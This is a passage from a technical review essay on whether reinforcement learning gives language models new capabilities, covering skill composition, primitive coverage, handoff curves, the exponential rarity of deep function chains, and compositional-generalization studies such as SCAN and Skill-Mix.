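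These findings make suppression plausible, but they don't show that it happened to Llama. Llama wrote the first-stage answers itself, which should limit how much training on them changed it. But it wrote them with the code in view and then had to reproduce them without seeing the code, which is a considerable change.

The Countdown results hint that training damaged the model. The model trained only on strings failed completely, although the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can do simple arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues take the failure to mean that the model lacked Countdown's primitives, but it may instead have lost some of its ability to use arithmetic or to answer in the format Countdown required. They report no Countdown score for the original Llama, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The transfer to Countdown is not evidence against suppression, because if the first stage had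 taught a general habit of stopping after one step, undoing that habit on strings could help with Countdown too.

Researchers could test the objection fairly easily by showing the models nested calls *with* the function definitions in the prompt, before and after the first stage.

- If the original Llama solves many depth-three problems this way and the first-stage model solves few, the first stage suppressed an existing ability.
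- If both do well, the first-stage model can still compose, and its difficulty lies in recalling several memorized functions within one answer.
- If the original Llama also does badly, RL on pairs probably did add something that was missing all along.

Yuan and colleagues report no such test, and no later study appears to have run it on their models. The closest substitute is *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), where the prompts contained worked examples of simple tasks and of their combination. Success depended heavily on whether the model recognized the combination and matched each simple skill to the right step. Models can therefore fail to compose even when the prompt contains everything they need, so it would be wrong to assume that the original Llama would have passed. But those models had to infer the operations from examples, which is harder than reading a definition.

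If the suppression account is right, the experiment still shows that RL on pairs produced an ability the first-stage model lacked, and that RFT on pairs and RL on single functions did not. But it would not show that RL gave Llama an ability it had never had, because Llama may have been able to solve the "previously unsolvable" problems before the first stage of training.

Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They do acknowledge that their tasks are limited because they are synthetic, with skills that have clear boundaries and combine in simple ways, and they leave mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning to future work. They also say that having the primitives is sufficient, though perhaps not strictly necessary, for RL to unlock composition. Their claim that it is sufficient is already in doubt, since the models in *Select and Improve* had the necessary sub-skills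 and RL still didn't teach them to compose.

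## The view that composing is a separate skill a model may have or lack

RL taught Yuan and colleagues' model to compose skills but did not teach the models in *Select and Improve* to do so, although all of them had the component skills. People who hold the third view expect such mixed results. They think the ability to compose depends on the model and its stage of training, so there is no general answer to whether RL creates new capabilities.

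Qu proposes two measurements, taken before RL, that should indicate what RL can do for a given model. Kong and colleagues offer a theory of what a model learns when it learns to compose.

### Measuring a model before RL

Qu's first measurement is effective support, estimated by pass@k with k as large as the tester can afford.

The other measurement is *primitive coverage*. The tester splits a known correct solution into primitives and tests the model on each one separately. Coverage is the success rate on the weakest primitive:

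coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

where qⱼ is the success rate on primitive j. A model that performs two operations 99 percent of the time and a third 40 percent of the time has a coverage of 40 percent. Qu uses the minimum because one unreliable step can ruin a solution. However, the minimum doesn't capture how errors accumulate. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time has a coverage of 90 percent, but if the errors are independent, it completes the whole chain only 59 percent of the time.

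Combining the two measurements gives four cases.

| Support | Coverage | Qu's name for the case | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | RL makes existing solutions more common, with the largest gains at small k |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | RL raises success at both small and large k if training finds some correct solutions, and may do nothing otherwise |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | RL does little until other training supplies the missing primitives |
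| High | Low | Diagnostic mismatch | The tester has probably chosen the wrong primitives or tested them badly |

Qu uses these cases to reconcile the other two views. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models in the amplification case, while Yuan and colleagues studied a composition-limited model.

Qu also proposes a *handoff curve* to locate the difficulty within a solution. It extends the test that supplies the start of a correct solution. H(t) is the chance that the model finishes the solution after receiving its first t steps, so H(t) − H(0) is how much those steps help. If a model solves a three-step problem 2 percent of the time unaided, 5 percent after receiving one step and 90 percent after receiving two, the second step is the main obstacle.

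Qu reports no handoff curves, but An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, ran a similar test on three public benchmarks. They had a large model split each problem into steps, then gave six smaller models the solved steps one at a time on problems those models had failed. Models with similar overall scores often got stuck in different places. In one illustration, a model has to add up the eggs a farmer uses, subtract them from the total, and multiply the remainder by a price. It fails when given the sum but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction. An and colleagues conclude that the model can't combine subtraction with multiplication. A model that couldn't subtract would produce the same pattern, so this conclusion also needs a separate test of subtraction.

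More help doesn't always improve the result. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that for 68 to 75 percent of problems, a model that succeeded with part of a worked solution did not always succeed when given more of its steps. A handoff curve can therefore rise and fall, so measuring it at a single point could be misleading.

### The five-digit experiment

Qu's experiment with five-digit strings used three small models: Google's Gemma-3-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Rotating a string moves its first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. Adding three to the first digit, and keeping only the last digit of the sum, then gives 12134.

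Before RL, Qu trained six versions of each model. Some learned only to rotate, while others learned both operations. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. Every version went through the same RL procedure three times, with a reward only if every intermediate result was correct. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on the 150 test problems before and after RL.

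| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

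The fourth row has the clearest evidence that composing skills is separate from having them, because all three models knew both operations but RL helped only Gemma. However, a hundred worked examples of combining the operations were enough for RL to improve the other two models as well.

Before RL, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its later success doesn't show that RL created composition from nothing. If it solved each of those six exactly once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the test would contain no successes nearly two-thirds of the time, so the test was too small to reliably detect an ability this rare. Qu gives no matching count for the two Qwen models, so it isn't clear whether they had no successes in training or merely too few.

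Some of the gains also follow the pattern Qu expected. When Qwen3 had learned both operations and studied 300 mixed examples, RL raised pass@1 by 24 points and pass@64 by only 11, as in the amplification case. When the same model had learned only rotation before studying the 300 examples, RL raised pass@64 by 34 points, twice as much as pass@1.

The versions in the third row were trained to add three only within the mixed examples, never as a separate task. Before RL, they failed at least 99 percent of the time when asked to add three and do nothing else. Yet they sometimes solved problems that required adding three, and RL made those solutions much more common. They can't have skipped the addition, because the checker verified each intermediate result. Qu concludes that testing an operation on its own can miss a skill that a model has only in context.

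### How well the measurements predict

Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what support predicts. In the table, support is the better predictor. Nine of the 18 versions solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts before RL, and RL improved all nine. Of the nine that solved none, RL improved only one, the Gemma version that had learned both operations. Support therefore correctly predicts the result for 17 of the 18 versions. Coverage does so for only 13, because RL failed to improve two versions with perfect coverage and improved three with almost none.

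Coverage does seem to affect what a model learns from worked combinations. A hundred mixed examples didn't help the models that could only rotate, but they raised the models that knew both operations to between 5 and 55 percent before any RL. The second group had also had more training, which may explain part of the difference. Still, knowing the parts may help a model learn to compose from examples, even if it doesn't predict whether RL alone will work.

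A more basic problem is where to draw the boundaries between the cases. Qu has no principled way to decide how much support counts as high, and suggests setting the threshold according to how many samples RL training will draw. Before RL, about 5 percent of the answers Yuan and colleagues' model gave to depth-three problems were correct. That is low support with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but it could be high with a thousand. The same model could therefore be classed as composition-limited or ready for amplification, depending on k.

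This flexibility makes the view hard to refute. Its defenders can say that the model had enough support if RL works and too little if RL fails. Qu tries to prevent this by requiring testers to classify the model before RL. But all three models in the fourth row of the table were composition-limited, and the classification did not indicate that RL would help only one of them.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 models that had been further trained, mostly with RL, from two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Duan focused on competition problems that the base model solved in fewer than about 10 percent of attempts. Models that shared a base tended to improve on the same problems, even when different groups had trained them by different methods. But the average gains for the two bases had a correlation of only 0.25, so what RL fixes depends heavily on the model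 it starts from, as the third view predicts.

Duan also found that the base model's success rate poorly predicted which problems would improve. Its correlation with the gains was 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other, while a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9. The best predictors available before training explained less than a third of the predictable variation. The gains of another model trained from the same base were a better predictor.

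This doesn't directly contradict Qu's result. The base models had solved every problem in Duan's main analysis at least once, so the analysis can't test the difference between no successes and a few. Bansal and colleagues also found pass@k useful for predicting whether RL would improve a saved copy of a model overall, which is easier than predicting which individual problems it would improve on. Still, something about the base model other than its success rate clearly matters. It could be the ability to compose, which Duan didn't measure.

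Coverage is even harder to measure on ordinary problems, because there is no agreed way to divide them into primitives. An and colleagues tried several levels of detail before grouping the steps into 40 skills for the GSM8K word problems and 20 for each of the other benchmarks. Their six models solved between 78 and 94 percent of the GSM8K problems but scored only 11 to 29 percent on a separate test of extracting quantities from text. Solving a word problem requires finding the numbers in it, so the separate test probably didn't measure the skill the models were using. Because of this diagnostic mismatch, a tester who trusted the coverage figure would wrongly conclude that the models lacked that skill.

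### Routing as something a model learns

Kong and colleagues say a model needs two kinds of reusable module: *skills*, such as the string functions, and *routing mechanisms*, which are particular ways of passing results between skills. In a three-step problem, for example, the last function might receive only the first step's result, or the first two steps' results joined together. A model could know all three functions but be able to handle only one of these arrangements. On this account, composing is a collection of small abilities that a model can gain or lose separately.

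The theory explains why worked solutions may fail to teach these modules separately. If a textbook always follows "write the problem as two equations" with "isolate one variable and substitute it into the other equation", a learner could absorb both steps as a single routine. A solution that writes the same equations and then subtracts one from the other gives the learner evidence that the first step can be used without substitution. Qu's models that could add three only inside a longer problem may have learned this kind of combined routine.

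Kong and colleagues prove a result about this limitation. Suppose the worked solutions for a problem cover only a share s of the valid ways to solve it, weighted by how common each way is. Then no amount of this data can tell a learner whether the remaining ways exist. They measure the difference between the true set of solutions and the set that the learner sees as

2(1 − s)

averaged over problems, on a scale from 0 to 2. If the worked solutions cover 70 percent, the difference is 0.6. Any evidence that two modules are separate may lie entirely in the missing 30 percent.

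RL can supply some of that evidence, because the model writes varied solutions of its own and RL reinforces the useful steps in them.

Another theorem gives conditions under which the modules can be recovered from the solutions. Informally, each module must affect the text in a recognizable way, and at least one clue in the text must depend on that module alone. Only some combinations of steps can be valid, and no two modules can have the same connections to the rest. The patterns in the solutions must also come from the underlying structure, not from coincidence. Under these and some more technical conditions, the full distribution of solutions determines the modules and their connections, though not the modules' names.

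These assumptions are strong and would be hard to check for mathematics written in ordinary language. The theorem also concerns what the data determines, so it doesn't prove that a neural network trained by RL will find the modules.

A third theorem guarantees that modules in a new combination fit together consistently if every local connection in the new problem has already occurred in training. Roughly, if a model has learned to pass the result of compress to duplicate, and the result of duplicate to a function that reverses strings, then chaining all three requires no new connection. The theorem doesn't apply to a problem that sends two results to the same function if that never happened in training.

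The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The RL-trained model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment combined functions that it had never had to combine during RL. If every pair of functions counts as a separate connection, that model did better than the theorem guarantees.

### Training with modules left out

Kong and colleagues tested their account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and ten routing mechanisms of their own. They first trained the model to imitate correct solutions to three-function problems, then used RL on problems of the same depth. The model did not practise any function in isolation at either stage. RL still raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 points, which suggests that it had learned to separate the parts from the combinations.

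They also compared two kinds of RL training from the same starting model, testing both on unseen four-function problems. The starting model solved 4.8 percent. After 300 steps of RL on single functions it solved 14.8 percent, and after 300 steps on three-function problems it solved 42.6 percent. The difference fits the idea that a model has to practise combining functions to learn how to combine them. Some of the difference may also arise because four-function problems look much more like three-function problems than like single functions.

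The most direct evidence that routing can be learned separately comes from Kong and colleagues, who removed from RL training every problem that used one particular routing mechanism. The model became worse at unseen problems that needed that mechanism. Adding back shorter problems that used it restored most of the lost accuracy, more than adding back longer ones did.

The parallel with their experiments on missing functions isn't exact. In those experiments, the researchers could compare composites with isolated practice, and isolated practice gave only a partial recovery. They couldn't make that comparison for routing, because a model can't practise passing results between functions without using functions.

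The earlier imitation stage also mattered. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of that stage but included them in RL, the model reached 36 percent on unseen three-function problems, compared with 55 percent when nothing was left out. Accuracy on familiar combinations hardly changed. RL also improved performance on unseen combinations most when its problems did not overlap with those in the imitation stage, and least when the imitation stage had covered them all. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that a model discovers less during RL when it has already studied solutions to the same questions.

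Kong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two publicly released models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They used a language model to label the mathematical skills in solutions to 643 problems. The second model, which they treat as the RL-trained one, used a wider variety of two-skill and three-skill sequences. This is much weaker evidence than the string experiments, because the researchers did not control how either model was trained.

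### Whether composing is one skill

The evidence so far suggests that composing is several separate skills rather than one general skill that a model could use with any skills it knows. The data-structure experiments in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested three kinds of composing: repeating one operation many times, switching between inserting and deleting items, and working along separate branches before merging the results. RL on single operations helped slightly with repetition, but it gave little or no benefit once the model had to switch operations. RL on composites helped with all three, but accuracy on the branching tasks still fell sharply as the problems got longer.

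*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) presents a more serious difficulty. The experiments stored each skill, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits, as a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of a model's input, without changing the model itself. With two blocks in one prompt, the models applied both skills in the right order at most 7.6 percent of the time on average. When they ran one skill, wrote down the result and ran the other skill in a separate call, they succeeded between 88 and 100 percent of the time. The models could execute each skill and use a written intermediate result, but they usually couldn't do both steps in a single pass.

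Training a block alongside other learned blocks largely fixed this, but only for those particular partners. On two Qwen models, median accuracy reached 98.0 and 95.3 percent. The researchers then replaced each partner with another block that had separately learned the same operation. Each replacement worked at least 90 percent of the time on its own, but accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent.

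So a model can compose two skills and fail when one is replaced by an equivalent it learned separately. In that setting, it makes little sense to ask whether the model has the skill of composing, because the answer depends on which two blocks are in the prompt. But blocks attached to a fixed model may be a special case. RL normally adjusts the model's own weights, so it can change how the model handles many skills at once. Yuan and colleagues found that the change carried over to functions the model had never combined during RL.

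## How fast combinations multiply, and why deep ones almost never appear in samples

All three views depend on how often a combination appears in a model's output before training. Very low rates are hard to measure by sampling, but they can be calculated for a simple enough task.

### The growth with depth

With n functions there are n choices at each step, so there are n^d possible chains of depth d. The 25 string functions give 625 chains at depth two and 9,765,625 at depth five.

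Errors in execution add up along any chain, but in a searched composite the model also has to find the right one. Suppose a puzzle shows one string before and after a transformation, and exactly one chain of five functions turns the first into the second. Suppose also that the model chooses each function blindly, so that it is right 1 time in 25, and then executes the right function correctly 9 times in 10. If the steps are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability

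(0.9/25)^5 ≈ 0.00000006,

or about 6 in 100 million. Execution errors account for little of this, since a model that knew the chain would succeed 59 percent of the time. For an even chance of one success, a tester would need about 11 million samples. Pass@1024 is about 0.00006.

The table gives the same calculation for other depths. The last column is the share of prompts for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

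| Depth | Possible chains | Success per attempt | Pass@1024 | Prompts with a success in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3.6% | Nearly 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 625 | 0.13% | 73% | 2% |
| 3 | 15,625 | 1 in 21,000 | 4.7% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 1 in 600,000 | 0.17% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 1 in 17 million | 0.006% | 1 in a million |

A tester with 1,024 attempts per problem would probably conclude that this model can solve problems at depth two but not at depth four, although it is guessing at both depths.

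RL draws far fewer samples per problem. With 16 samples per prompt, only about one depth-five prompt in a million would give GRPO a success to learn from. Qu's Gemma model solved six problems when 64 answers were sampled for each of 2,000 problems. The same amount of sampling on depth-five puzzles would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing even one success.

### Learning short chains first

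At depth two, about one prompt in 50 produces a success, which gives RL something to reinforce. Suppose training raises the success rate at depth two to 25 percent, and every step of a longer chain improves equally. Each step then succeeds half the time, and a depth-five attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 percent, roughly 500,000 times the original rate. About 40 percent of groups of 16 attempts would now contain a success, so RL could train on depth five directly.

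The assumption that the improvement carries over equally is doubtful. The nearest evidence comes from *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), in which Zhao, Kaur and colleagues studied language skills such as metaphor and logical inference. They trained Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-Chat to imitate short texts that each illustrated one or two skills, then asked it to combine skills it had not practised combining. Its success rate rose from 4 to 25 percent with three skills, and from 1 to 5 percent with four. When trained only on single-skill texts, it reached 5 percent with three skills and 1 percent with four.

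Practice on pairs helped with larger combinations, but much less than the calculation assumes. The trained model succeeded on 75 percent of pairs. If each skill had succeeded independently at the same rate, the model would have succeeded on about 65 percent of combinations of three skills and 56 percent of combinations of four. The experiment also used a model from 2023, imitation instead of RL, and prompts that named the skills, so it can't show how much RL on short searched chains would help with longer ones.

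### Where the calculation can mislead

The puzzle has only one correct chain, but many real problems have several. If 1,000 of the nearly 10 million chains worked, an attempt would be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed, and around 11,000 samples would give an even chance of finding one. Some chains are also longer than necessary, as with compress(duplicate(x)).

The steps are rarely independent either. A correct first step often makes the next one easier to find. A model that writes out its working can also try a chain, notice that the result is wrong and try another, so one sampled answer may contain dozens of attempts.

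The assumption that the model chooses blindly matters most. If it could narrow the 25 functions to two plausible ones at every step, it would solve the depth-five puzzle about once in 54 attempts instead of once in 17 million. The success rate would still fall exponentially with depth, but the base of the exponential would be the number of plausible options at each step, which may be far smaller than the number of functions the model has learned.

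A model's biases can also make it do worse than random guessing. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* reports that adding worked examples of one simple task to the prompt made models more likely to do only that task when asked for a combination. Such a model could fail on combinations that random guessing would occasionally get right.

### With unlimited samples, every model can do everything

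People who say that a base model "could already" solve a problem often mean only that it gives the solution some probability. As Wu and colleagues point out, nearly every language model does that for every solution. The reason is the softmax function, which converts the network's score z for each possible next token into a probability:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A language model computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is never zero, so the product of an answer's token probabilities isn't zero either. Any solution will therefore turn up with enough samples, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens.

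The same is true of a network that has learned nothing. If it gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, it will write any particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. By this standard, no training, including the pre-training that taught the model language, has ever added a capability.

The case for treating very rare solutions as absent is partly practical, since RL will never reward them and users will never see them. It also rests on how such solutions are found. When the blind model finally solves the depth-five puzzle after millions of attempts, it has executed the functions, but it hit on the right order by chance and the checker confirmed it, much as someone can open a five-digit lock by trying all 100,000 codes without knowing the right one.

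Defenders of the "no new capability" view can reply that the tester chooses the sampling budget. A laboratory that draws 1,000 samples from a model will report that the solution is absent, while one that draws 100 million from the same model will almost certainly find it. If a capability's absence depended on the budget, an old model would gain new capabilities whenever cheaper computing let testers draw more samples.

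This is a good objection to any fixed cut-off. But the success rate depends on the model and its sampling settings, not on how many samples the tester can draw. If training raises it from 6 in 100 million to 3 in 100, the model has changed a great deal. Where the primitives can be counted, blind guessing also provides a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of samples, and a model that only matches it has no information about which chain to use. A model that solved the depth-five puzzle once in 100,000 attempts would be doing about 165 times better than chance, so it would have some information.

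### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the budget part of the definition. Let π be a source of good answers, π̂ the model, and N the number of samples. Their *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random problem and y is an answer drawn from the source. It gives the share of the source's answers that the model produces at least N times less often than the source does. Despite the name, a low value is good.

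In the depth-five puzzle, a source that always writes the correct chain gives that chain a probability of 1, and the blind model gives it about 1 in 17 million. The model therefore covers the puzzle at N = 20 million but not at N = 1,024. If a tenth of the problems in a test were like this and the rest were easy, Cov_1024 would be 0.1.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a reward function picks the best. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, citing the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues.

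They also show that standard measures of training progress can miss what happens to rare answers. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π̂ over all answers, whereas coverage measures how many answers have a very large ratio. In models trained on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did when N was large.

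In the same experiments, KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage did not depend on length. Part of their theory explains how this is possible by considering how much choice an answer involves. Most tokens are almost fully determined by the ones before them, so a 1,000-token solution with five difficult decisions is more like a five-step puzzle than a 1,000-step one. Counting every written step would make the solution seem far rarer than it is.

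For these results, Chen and colleagues assume that the source of the training text gives good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and they see little hope of good coverage otherwise. This assumption is often in doubt for deep combinations.

### More combinations than training examples

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the fact that no training text could include every combination of skills. With 10,000 skills, for example, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. A model competent on even a tenth of those sets would have mastered about 40 trillion, far more than its training text could have demonstrated. It must therefore have learned to combine skills in ways it had never seen.

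They also give a theoretical reason to expect this as models grow. In their framework, understanding a piece of text requires several skills drawn at random from a long list. They assume that the observed scaling laws hold, so a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves a model's avoidable prediction error. It follows that after a tenfold increase, a model will be at least as competent on pairs of skills as it was on single skills, and after another tenfold increase, it will be at least that competent on sets of four.

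The conclusion depends on skills mixing randomly in text, but some skills rarely appear together. It also depends on a model's mistakes on comprehension questions closely tracking its prediction error. The theory concerns understanding text that already combines skills, which is easier than finding the combination that solves a problem.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with writing prompts that drew on 101 language skills, each covered in Wikipedia, and 100 topics. Each prompt gave a model k random skills and a topic, and asked for at most k − 1 sentences on that topic that illustrated all the skills. In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill prompt themselves.

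GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 test, earned full marks on 36 percent of the five-skill prompts and 29 percent of the six-skill ones, counting the best of three answers. Most other models were already failing on three-skill prompts. Under stricter rules, which excluded common skills and gave no credit for skills named in the answer, GPT-4's scores fell to 12 and 8 percent.

Yu and colleagues used the stricter scores to estimate whether GPT-4 could have been copying. In RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they estimated that there were at most 50 billion sentences, that the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of them, and that the average topic appeared in at most 0.22 percent. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given set of five skills and a given topic is at most

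0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7 percent of the five-skill combinations would appear in the collection, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent. Even if GPT-4 had seen and reproduced all of that 7 percent, over a third of its successes would have been new combinations.

That margin is small. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and they used RedPajama in place of GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not released. If the true frequency were twice their estimate, the five-skill result would show nothing. The six-skill result has a much larger margin, because the same calculation gives at most 0.1 percent, compared with GPT-4's 8 percent. It is reasonable evidence that a model can produce a combination that is missing from its training text.

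Those scores are now out of date. A more recent test, in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), links two to ten questions from different fields. For example, a model might derive a mathematical result and then use it to plan a schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 4 to 5 points lower on these linked questions than on multi-step questions that used a single skill. The much smaller Qwen3-4B fell nearly 13 points, from 28.4 to 15.8 percent. Models often failed because they kept using the previous step's skill when the next question needed a different one.

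These small losses don't contradict the exponential calculation. The test supplies each question in order, so the model never has to search for a plan. The scores are also averages over individual steps, so they don't show how often a model got a whole chain right.

### Shortening the search by naming combinations

A learner can make a deep solution easier to find by turning parts of it into single steps. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does this while it learns to write small programs. It repeats three stages:

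1. It searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks.
2. It looks for useful pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them to its library as new functions.
3. It trains a neural network, on old solutions and on problems it has made up, to predict which functions a new task will need.

A function that does the work of several primitive steps is sometimes called a *macro*. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with basic list operations and worked through 109 tasks, including sorting a list of numbers. After six rounds, it took less than ten minutes of searching to find a sorting program that made only five calls to its library. The program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, using a macro for "the nth largest" that DreamCoder had built from earlier macros. Written in the starting operations, the same program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate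 that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the library a little. The neural network also helped with the ten-minute search, and the 10^72 years is the time needed to find that particular program, though a shorter sorting program might exist. But the gap is so large that neither point changes the conclusion.

Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely options at each step. Macros reduce depth, but each one adds an option and so increases breadth. Without execution errors, a model that chooses blindly among 25 functions would find the right chain for the depth-five string puzzle about once in 10 million attempts. If it added 25 useful pairs of functions to its list as macros, and the solution consisted of two of those pairs and one single function,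 it could solve the puzzle with three choices from 50 options and would succeed about once in 120,000 attempts. If it added all 625 pairs instead, it would have 650 options at each step and would succeed about one-ninth as often as with no macros.

Macros therefore help only if the learner picks combinations that are likely to be useful again. DreamCoder learned which combinations were worth keeping by solving easier tasks first. The starting operations did not contain that information, and without it DreamCoder could not have found the sorting program. This gain doesn't count under the closure argument, because the starting operations can already express every program that DreamCoder's library can.

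## Whether having the parts already gives a model the whole

Researchers can test the closure argument. If a model that has the parts already has their combinations, then a model that has practised only the parts should also manage the combinations. Researchers call this *compositional generalization*.

### From systematicity to SCAN

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), argues that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property of human thought *systematicity*, and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that keep their meaning when they change places. They argued that someone could train a neural network to handle both sentences or only the first, so being a neural network doesn't explain why people who have one ability also have the other.

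Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their SCAN dataset pairs short commands with actions, so that "jump twice" means two jumps and "walk left" means a left turn followed by a walk. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, their networks got over 99 percent of the test commands right. In a harder version, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, along with many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". At best, they got about 1 percent of test commands like "jump twice" right.

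Those networks had the part and had used "twice" correctly with every other verb, but they had apparently learned what to do with "walk twice" and "run twice" without learning a rule that applied to every verb.

Lake and Baroni later showed that neural networks can do better. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to work out each language from a few examples, then combine its words. On new languages, it was about as accurate as human volunteers. The same method also solved SCAN's "jump" problem almost perfectly, although it still failed on sequences longer than those in training. A network can therefore become systematic, at least within limits, but this one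 did so through extensive practice at combining words.

### How often a model should succeed

A model can also fail at a composite task because its parts are unreliable, so a fair test needs an estimate of how often the model should succeed. Suppose it gets each step right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It should solve 81 percent of two-step problems (0.9²) and about 73 percent of three-step problems (0.9³). These predicted rates are the *independence benchmark*, and errors on individual steps are enough to explain a score close to it.

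Yuan and colleagues trained a model by RL on single functions. It scored about 90 percent on problems with one function but under 25 percent on problems that composed two.

The gap remains even if the two steps' errors aren't independent. If each step still succeeds 90 percent of the time, the worst case is that their errors never fall on the same problem, which makes 10 + 10 = 20 percent of the answers wrong and leaves 80 percent correct. A score under 25 percent means that the steps failed much more often inside the composite than on their own.

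Longer strings probably account for some of the lost accuracy. The first-stage training used strings of 3 to 10 characters, but the duplicate function turns 10 characters into 20, so the next function may have to work on a longer string than any in that training. String length can't account for all of the loss, because in over half of its failures on three-function problems the model ignored the composition altogether.

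Even a score far below the benchmark doesn't show whether the model is unable to combine the functions or can combine them but doesn't recognize that it should.

### Practice on single operations and on sequences

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares practice on parts with practice on wholes in more detail. It represents each task as a *dependency graph*, where each node is one use of a skill and an arrow leads from one node to another that uses its result. The graphs distinguish the paper's three kinds of composing: repetition, switching between operations, and branching.

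The branching tasks use segment trees, which repeatedly divide a list in half and record facts about each piece. One of these facts is the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers. In the list [4, −1, 2, −6], that total is 5, from 4 − 1 + 2. The run crosses the middle, so neither half contains all of it. The model has to add the largest total of a run that ends where the left half ends, which is 3, to the largest total of a run that begins where the right half begins, which is 2. It can do this only if it kept both totals from its earlier work.

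The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, one on single operations and the other on composites. For repetition and switching, they used arrays, binary search trees (branching structures that keep numbers in order) and three other common data structures. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems up to length 30.

Training on composite tasks also improved performance on their parts, while training on the parts did little for the composite tasks. This gap was smallest for repetition, larger for switching, and largest for branching. In the switching tasks, the version trained on single operations performed about the same as the untrained model, regardless of the number of switches. Two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. In the branching tasks, all versions were nearly perfect on the separate steps,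 but the one trained on those steps quickly fell to near zero on the full task as the lists grew longer.

The comparison favours composites in one respect, because both versions took the same number of training steps, but a sequence of ten insertions gives a model ten times as much practice as a single insertion. The extra practice might explain part of the difference in the simpler chains, but it doesn't explain the difference well in the branching tasks, where the model hardly needed any more practice on the parts.

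Practising composite tasks also did not make up for a missing component skill. A model that had practised building trees from single numbers improved only slightly at building trees from points in two dimensions, which requires a new way of splitting the data. Training directly on the two-dimensional task helped much more.

The researchers also ran a small test on tool use, where the model turns a request into calls to outside software. Again, practice on single calls didn't prepare it well for requests that needed several. But some of these requests only repeat a call, such as looking up the weather in several cities, and no call depends on another's result. Such a request tests whether the model makes all the calls it needs to, which is only part of composing.

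### Why good parts don't guarantee a good whole

The same paper includes a theorem about this asymmetry. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations. Then

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε,

where C measures how well the single-operation practice covered the situations that come up in the whole task. For each situation, it compares the average number of times the situation occurs in a correct run with its share of the practice problems, and C is the largest of these ratios.

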